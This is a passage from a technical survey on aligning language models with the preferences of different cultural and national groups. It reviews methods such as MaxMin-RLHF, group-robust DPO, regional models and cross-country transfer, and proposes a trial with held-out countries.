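Tuning can also introduce new errors. The general OpenAssistant model got 59 of the 122 Mexican pairs wrong. Ordinary tuning corrected about 20 of these but caused about 9 new errors. Oh and colleagues didn't use the country models to tune a language model, so nobody knows whether users would notice the difference. They also warn that treating a country as one culture can hide its minorities and that others could use the same technique for regional propaganda. They don't report any developer using it.

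### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who wants a single model for everyone can instead change the objective, so that training improves the result for whichever group is doing worst. Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery applied this principle to a choice between finished models. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied it to training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

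Here $r_u$ is a separate reward model for group $u$. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. At each tuning step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

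In the two-group example, ordinary RLHF gave group A's preferred answer, X, 97% of the time. If each group's scores for X and Y average zero, MaxMin-RLHF would give each answer half the time. That split would be the same if group B made up 3% of raters instead of 30%, because the formula doesn't include group size.

However, the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores, while MaxMin-RLHF compares the scores themselves across groups. If each group's less preferred answer scores zero instead, group A's average reward is $1.39q$ and group B's is $2.20(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of X. These are equal at $q=0.61$. If the preferred answer scores zero, the averages are equal at $q=0.39$. All three versions fit the ratings equally well, so the developer has to decide how to compare the groups' satisfaction.

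Chakraborty and colleagues first showed the problem by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposing instructions. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority.

They then tuned Tülu 2 7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. In one pair of groups, the model tuned with a single reward model, trained on ten times as much data from the majority as from the minority, won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have used equal amounts of data from each group, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which gave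 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 requests, so this difference could easily be chance.

The majority lost nothing in these tests, but it would lose in the two-group example. One reason may be that some of the simulated preferences were compatible. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short, positive review could satisfy both.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, used the same principle without separate reward models. (They call the method GRPO, but it is unrelated to the GRPO in the five-country study.) They choose the language model that makes the largest DPO loss of any group as small as possible:

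$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;D_g),$$

where $D_g$ is group $g$'s preference data. During training, each group has a weight that grows with its past losses, so the model learns more from groups whose choices it predicts badly. The method also adjusts for group size and adds the group's name to the request.

When requests name the group, the model in the two-group example can give A and B different answers. The lowest possible loss is then 0.50 for group A and 0.33 for group B, because B's members agree with one another more. Group A therefore counts as worst-off, although pooled training had favoured it. Its loss is higher because its members' choices are harder to predict, which doesn't mean that the model serves them badly. If the requests didn't name the groups, the best compromise would be to leave the starting model unchanged, with a loss of 0.69 for both.

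Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the small model Gemma 2B. Compared with training that treated all the data alike, the variant reduced the largest loss, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries, though they show these results only in charts. Egypt and Japan appear to have started worst. Japan had the most data, so a shortage of examples can't be the only problem.

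For each question, training treated the country's most popular answer as the preferred one. If 51% of Egyptians chose an answer, the model learned it as the Egyptian answer. This could encourage stereotypes, and that effect wouldn't show up in the accuracy figures.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group can reduce average performance, and they offer a setting that balances the two. Their method brings little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. *MPO* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs less computing power, noting that MaxMin-RLHF can be unstable and that training several reward models is computationally demanding. Neither team reports that a developer has adopted its method.

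### Harms that depend on local knowledge

Recognising that a request is harmful can also require local knowledge. "Why shouldn't the Badjao be educated?" may look like an ordinary question to someone who doesn't know that the Badjao are an indigenous people in the Philippines whom the education system has left out. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful requests and labelled about a third of them local rather than global.

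They used a small sample of these requests to generate thousands more and had GPT-4 choose the better of two model answers to each. These pairs made up 15% of the training data, and the rest came from general requests. The team then tuned an older version of the multilingual model Aya 23 8B in six languages, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.

Harmful answers fell by 54.7% on a test that used the same requests in every language. The tuned model also won 71% of comparisons with the original on general requests. On the requests written by native speakers, results after DPO depended on which harms the training covered:

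| Harms in training data | Harmful answers to local requests | Harmful answers to global requests |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms alone gave the best protection against both local and global harms, while training on both kinds was no better than training on global harms alone. The researchers can't fully explain this, but it at least suggests that training on local examples doesn't have to weaken protection against more familiar harms.

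Harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi but by only 32% in French, where harmful answers to local requests increased. The tuned model also translated less well than the original, probably because the training data contained no translation tasks. Neither general test shows whether the tuned model began to refuse harmless questions about groups such as the Badjao.

GPT-4, which graded the answers, missed much of the harm. In a sample that native speakers also judged, GPT-4 rated 30.8% of answers harmful before tuning and 14.4% after, while the native speakers rated 56.7% harmful before and 30.5% after. Aakanksha and colleagues worked at Cohere, which developed Aya, but they do not say whether any released model uses this training.

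### Models built for one region

Some developers have built models for particular countries or language groups. Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2 are for Indian users, Nanda is for Hindi speakers and Jais is for Arabic speakers. Agarwal and colleagues compared six Indian models with six global ones, including GPT-4o, to test whether regional models match local values more closely or only handle the local languages.

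One study tested Indian models on 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differed clearly, scoring them from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India when asked in English without a cultural prompt. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1, the model its developer started from. On the World Values Survey map, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was. The map uses only ten questions and two dimensions, so the 94-question result is stronger evidence.

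Regional training did not reliably add knowledge either. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to quiz questions about each country, for the original model and the Indian model built on it.

| Original model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
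| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

The test had only 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States. Agarwal and colleagues asked each question 120 times and counted many of the changes in score as significant, but repeating a question doesn't show how a model would do on different questions. The changes of two or three points are too small to interpret. Gajendra's losses are more convincing. The results show no sign of the large gain in knowledge about India that one might expect.

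Japanese models show that regional training can work much better. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that were further pretrained on Japanese text and then supervised fine-tuned. On the Japanese part of CARE, this training raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.63 to 5.69, Gemma 2 9B from 5.09 to 6.51 and Mistral 7B from 2.34 to 3.41. Tuning the Swallow models on CARE's preference data added only another 0.1 to 0.4 points. Most of the problem for Japanese seems to have been missing knowledge.

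The two findings are compatible because CARE tested cultural knowledge in Japanese, while Agarwal and colleagues mainly tested values and knowledge in English. But asking in Hindi hardly changed the opinion results, so the language of the test doesn't fully explain the difference. The amount of local text may matter more, and Agarwal and colleagues also blame a shortage of Indian pretraining material. A regional model may therefore close a service gap without closing the representation gap.

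Regional models can also reproduce stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indians write short texts on subjects such as their favourite food or festival, some without help and others with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, a model built in India. Suggestions from both models made the writing more Western or presented Indian culture as exotic. Each version of the task had only 24 to 36 writers, too few to establish which model was worse.

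## Whether fixes carry over to populations absent from training

The fixes described so far relied on preference data from the groups they were meant to help, or at least on some knowledge of those groups. Large preference datasets cover few countries, so most populations will benefit only if training on other people's preferences helps them too.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

This section distinguishes three situations in which researchers call people or groups "unseen" or "held out". The easiest is a *new person*, where the training data include other people from the same country. A *related country* is harder. The training data include nobody from that country but do include countries that share its language or region, as when a developer trains on Mexicans and Chileans and tests on Peruvians. The hardest is a *distant country*, where the training data include neither the country nor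 its language.

Good results for new people are weak evidence that a model will do well for new countries, because it can learn a country's typical preferences from other people who live there. "Unseen" also means only absent from the preference data, since a base model has normally been trained on some text about every country.

### Why groups A and B do not determine group C

In the example of the family quarrel, members of group A pick the blunt answer X with probability 0.8 and members of group B with probability 0.1. If a third group, C, supplied no ratings, its probability of picking X could be anything from 0 to 1 as far as training is concerned, because the training loss has no term for C's choices. A million more ratings from A and B would make the estimates for those two groups more precise but wouldn't help estimate C's probability.

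To predict C's choices, the developer has to assume some link between the groups. For example, it could assume that the log-odds of picking X change in a straight line with some characteristic of the group. Suppose 70% of group A, 20% of group B and 50% of group C say in a survey that they value frankness. The line through A and B then gives members of C a 49% chance of picking X. If the characteristic is instead median age, and the three groups' median ages are 30, 40 and 28, the line gives C an 89% chance. Both lines fit the ratings from A and B perfectly, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

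Ratings from more groups could show which traits predict a group's choices. If frankness predicts the choices of twenty groups and age doesn't, frankness is a reasonable guide to the choices of a twenty-first. The number of groups matters more for this test than the number of raters, and Community Alignment covers only five countries. A trait that predicts choices on one subject may also fail on another, because Khan and colleagues found that one or two cultural dimensions are a poor guide to the rest.

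What the base model learned from text about C can also serve as a link, but it is sometimes wrong. For example, GPT-5's answers moved closer to Chinese opinion after a prompt that named Iran.

### New people from familiar countries

Raj trained a reward model on the choices of 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. It predicted 64.0% of 5,402 choices correctly, about three points more than a much smaller reward model and 14 more than guessing, so preferences carry over from one person to another to some extent. On another set of choices, mostly made by people it had trained on, it got 68.3% right, which suggests that some of what it learned was specific to those people.

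The 64.0% accuracy is an average over a group in which more than 40% of people come from the United States and Britain, so accuracy could be much lower for people from smaller countries. Neither Raj nor Oh and colleagues left any country out of training. Oh and colleagues divided people within the same seven countries into training and test groups.

Raj's correction for individual rating habits doesn't help with predicting choices either. It estimates person $j$'s rating of an answer as

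$$\alpha_j\, r+\beta_j,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how that person uses the slider. If $\alpha_j$ is positive, the answer with the higher score also gets the higher predicted rating, so the predicted winner never changes. The correction also needs ratings from the person concerned. With three ratings it made predictions worse, and for someone who has supplied none it is the same as the correction for everyone.

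Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PALMs*, report results that look more like transfer to new populations. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. For each recorded choice, another model used five theories of personality, culture and values to explain why a person with that background might have made it. During preference tuning, the model received these reasons as context but was not trained to reproduce them. The Brazilian version correctly predicted 68.7% of Brazilian choices in PRISM, compared with 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For India, the figures were 64.2% and 59.3%.

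Both countries were already in the training data. The Brazilian version had trained on 94,380 pairs from Brazil in Community Alignment, and the Indian version on 192,696 pairs from India, so only the people and their requests were new.

The PRISM test is also very small. Agarwal and colleagues, who made the PLURAL dataset, count one PRISM participant from Brazil and nine from India. One person who rated four answers to each of six opening messages would give 36 pairs of answers. Even if these pairs were independent, the 68.7% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Later messages add more pairs, but from the same person.

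On a larger test of personal preferences, the PALMs versions averaged 66.9% and Gemini 64.5%. The same training with reasons that did not draw on the five theories gave a score of 53.3%, nine points below the original Llama. Training on a country's own data evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions, even for new people in countries included in the training data.

### A few examples from a new group

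Oh and colleagues describe two methods that assume a new group can supply a few ratings. Group Preference Optimization adds a separate module to a language model to predict a group's preferences. PAL learns a few typical patterns of preference, called prototypes, and represents each person as a weighted mix of them.

Suppose PAL's prototypes match groups A and B, with weight $w$ on A. The score difference between X and Y for a new person is then

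$$d=1.39\,w-2.20\,(1-w).$$

A person who picks X half the time fits a weight of 0.61. But if members of group C pick X 95% of the time, their score difference is 2.94, which is more than any mix of the two prototypes can give. With weights between 0 and 1, the closest fit is $w=1$, which predicts 80%. The method therefore works well for new groups whose tastes blend those in the data, but less well for groups whose tastes lie outside that range. According to Oh and colleagues, researchers have tested such methods mostly on synthetic or image preferences and have reported averages over all users, which do not show how well the methods work for any particular population.

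In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) try to adapt a language model to people's preferences using only a few hundred ratings. They run the rated answers through a language model, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and fit a linear classifier that uses them to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. They then use the classifier to label tens of thousands of unrated pairs of answers, and use those labels for ordinary preference tuning.

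On HH-RLHF, using 500 ratings in this way produced better models than tuning directly on them in four of five cases, according to a model that judged the answers. Direct tuning caught up with somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 real ratings.

They also tried the method on PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa, presumably all English speakers living in South Africa. They fitted a classifier to 500 of the group's ratings, used it to label about 27,000 PRISM pairs, and tuned a model on those labels. They trained the comparison model directly on all the ratings available from the group. In six of eight cases, the model tuned on the classifier's labels gave answers more similar to those the group had preferred. In the other two, both with DPO, its answers were slightly less similar. However, a text-similarity program made this comparison, and nobody from the group judged the answers. The improvement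 could also come from training on many more PRISM requests. The researchers could check this by tuning a third model on the real ratings of everyone in PRISM.

Galatolo and Beloucif also conclude that alignment erases unusual preferences from a model's activations. In a plot for Llama 3.2 1B, the average positions of preferred and rejected PRISM answers are clearly separated in the base model and much closer together in the tuned one. If this effect is general, fitting the classifier to a base model would be better.

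The evidence for erasure is weak. On standard datasets, tuning moved the average positions up to 40% further apart but usually changed the classifier's accuracy by less than three points. The distance between averages is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows about preferences. PRISM is also an odd example of unusual preferences, because many of its participants are American or British.

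### Whole countries left out

A fix can fail in a new country because people there ask about topics the training data didn't cover, or because they prefer different answers to familiar requests. Developers can address the first problem by having existing raters judge a wider range of requests. To address the second, they need raters from more groups. These raters should judge some of the same requests as everyone else, so that developers can distinguish differences in preferences from differences in topic.

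*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied topics and countries separately. The researchers tuned models to predict how people in a named country had answered World Values Survey questions, so the study tested how well the models predicted opinions rather than preferences between model answers. Training used 150 questions and 46 countries, none of them in Africa. The researchers tested the models on eight African countries, on a second group of countries with medium GDP, and on new questions. As a check, they repeated the tests after replacing the correct country's name with a randomly chosen one.

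The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where 1 is a perfect match (one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence).

| Test | Before tuning | Tuned, random country named | Tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
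| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

Tuning helped with countries outside the training data, but most of the improvement was not specific to them. For African countries and familiar questions, the score rose by 0.231 with the right country named and by 0.176 with a random one, so about three quarters of the gain came from learning how people in general answer these questions. The model's base version scored 0.768 without tuning, so about half of the gain only brought the chat model up to that level.

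The model did worse on new questions than on new countries. When the questions were new, it did about as well on African countries as on the countries it had trained on. For this task, training on a wider range of questions would probably help more than training on a wider range of countries. The model's predictions varied less between countries than the real answers did, so it may have done well on new countries partly by predicting similar answers for all of them.

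There is no sign in this test that having related countries in the training data helped. The data came from the World Values Survey and included Jordan, Iraq and Lebanon, which are Arabic-speaking like Egypt and Tunisia. But on familiar questions, the models were best at picking the most popular answer in the more distant Ethiopia and Nigeria, and on new questions they did especially badly in Egypt and Tunisia.

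*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested transfer to Arab countries more directly, by giving two models 12 examples from one culture and testing their everyday knowledge about Arab countries. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored about one percentage point lower with Indonesian examples than with the average Arab set, and about one point higher with American examples. On text completion, Arab examples worked better when placed in the prompt, but foreign examples worked better when the models were trained on them.

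If American examples help as much as Arab ones, they are probably teaching the models how to do the task rather than facts about Arab life. The questions also had right answers, so the results show little about whether preferences transfer.

### Surveys and behaviour in place of ratings

National surveys cover far more countries than preference datasets do, so they could supply data on populations those datasets leave out. PLURAL builds preference pairs from the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. Agarwal and colleagues gave language models a respondent's background and answers to related survey questions. The models then wrote everyday requests, each with one reply that suited the respondent's values and one that conflicted with them. The first release has about 500,000 of these reply pairs, based on 100 people in each of 20 countries.

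Researchers used DPO to tune Llama 3.1 8B separately for five countries, including Malaysia and Zimbabwe, neither of which is in the Community Alignment dataset. Each model then answered the 900 dilemmas based on the GLOBE study. The distance between its answers and its country's profile fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India).

Much of this improvement may also have little to do with which country the model was tuned for. Tuning reduced the model's distance from India's profile from 1.304 to 0.943 on a seven-point scale. The five tuned models differed from one another by only 0.089 on average, whereas the real country profiles differed by 0.494. If India's model differs from the other four by about that average, a model tuned for another country would be at most about 1.03 (0.943 + 0.089) from India's profile. Training on another country's data would then produce at least three quarters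 of the improvement.

This is encouraging for populations with no data of their own, but it also means that the models captured little of how countries differ. They kept only 18% of the real differences. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies instead kept up to 30%, so DPO accounts for part of the loss.

Evaluators in India, Japan and Brazil compared answers from the PLURAL models and the original Llama, and chose which was more typical of values in their country. They chose the PLURAL model's answer 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be due to chance. A person may find an answer typical and still dislike it. The evaluators also said which answer better matched their own values, but the published results do not include this. Nobody in Malaysia or Zimbabwe judged the models because Prolific had too few people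 there.

Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained models on behavioural data instead of surveys in *ALPHA*. They worked out which US states, age groups and genders each of 1.5 million adverts on Meta's platforms had reached most, adjusting for group size. They then trained models on tasks such as predicting an advert's main audience or rewriting it for a different one. The trained models were better than the original models at predicting opinions in surveys they had not been trained on.

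Groups that responded to similar adverts also tended to hold similar opinions, with a correlation of 0.87 for regions and 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender. But advertisers choose whom to target, so the data partly reflect their assumptions about each group. The training covered only groups within the United States, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report good results on a set of international survey questions, which is some evidence of transfer to other countries. A test that names the wrong country, like the one Cao and colleagues ran, would show how much of that success depends on the country.

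### Does transfer between languages bring the right values?

Some alignment carries over between languages. INF-ORM, a reward model trained mainly on English, did far better than guessing on the Vietnamese part of CARB. But Zephyr's almost entirely English training made it worse at extracting answers in most of the languages Ryan and colleagues tested.

Galatolo and Beloucif's classifiers identified the preferred answer 65% to 69% of the time in seven languages. This doesn't establish transfer between languages, since it is unclear whether the classifiers were trained on one language and tested on another.

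A model can transfer perfectly between languages without learning local values. Suppose American raters prefer blunt advice about family quarrels, and a reward model trained on their choices works equally well in Amharic. It will then score blunt advice higher in Amharic, whatever Ethiopians prefer. Such transfer is welcome for accuracy or clear writing, because people everywhere want much the same thing. On contested questions, better transfer makes a model apply the original raters' preferences more consistently to people who may not share them.

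Sharing a language doesn't make people's values the same either. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of five countries a survey respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the PLURAL pairs, which are all in English, compared with 20% for random guessing. The 78% may be somewhat inflated, because the models that wrote the pairs were given each respondent's background and could have added national stereotypes.

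### A trial that could settle the question

No published study appears to have left out whole countries in turn and then asked people there to choose between the resulting models' answers. For each country left out, researchers would need to tune three copies of the same starting model:

- a pooled model, tuned on ratings from all the other countries;
- a remedy model, tuned on the same ratings with the remedy added, such as survey data about the missing country;
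- a local model, tuned on the same number of ratings from the country itself.

People in that country who had supplied none of the ratings would compare each model's answers with the starting model's, in their own language and without knowing which was which. Some requests would be the same in every country, and others would be the participants' own. If $P$, $R$ and $L$ are the win rates of the pooled, remedy and local models, the share of the gap that the remedy closes is

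$$\frac{R-P}{L-P}.$$

If the pooled model had a win rate of 55%, the remedy 57% and the local model 61%, the remedy would close a third of the gap. If the local model did no better than the pooled one, the fraction would be meaningless. This could happen if people in the country want much the same as everyone else, or if tuning fails to capture what is distinctive about them, as in PLURAL. Researchers should therefore publish all three win rates. They should also test the remedy with data about the wrong country, to see whether it depends on local information.

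Leaving Italy out of training while keeping France would test whether a fix carries over to a related country. To test whether it carries over to a distant country, researchers would have to remove every country that shares that country's language or region.

The trial would need many countries. Suppose a remedy's benefit, $R-P$, varies between countries with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over five countries would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points, compared with 1.4 points over 20 countries. Recruiting more raters in the same five countries would not remove this uncertainty.

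Researchers could run a smaller version now with Community Alignment by training a reward model on four of its countries and predicting choices in the fifth. India would probably be the hardest test, especially if they also removed all the Hindi data. This would need no new ratings, but it would test only the reward model's predictions, and only for people who know some English.
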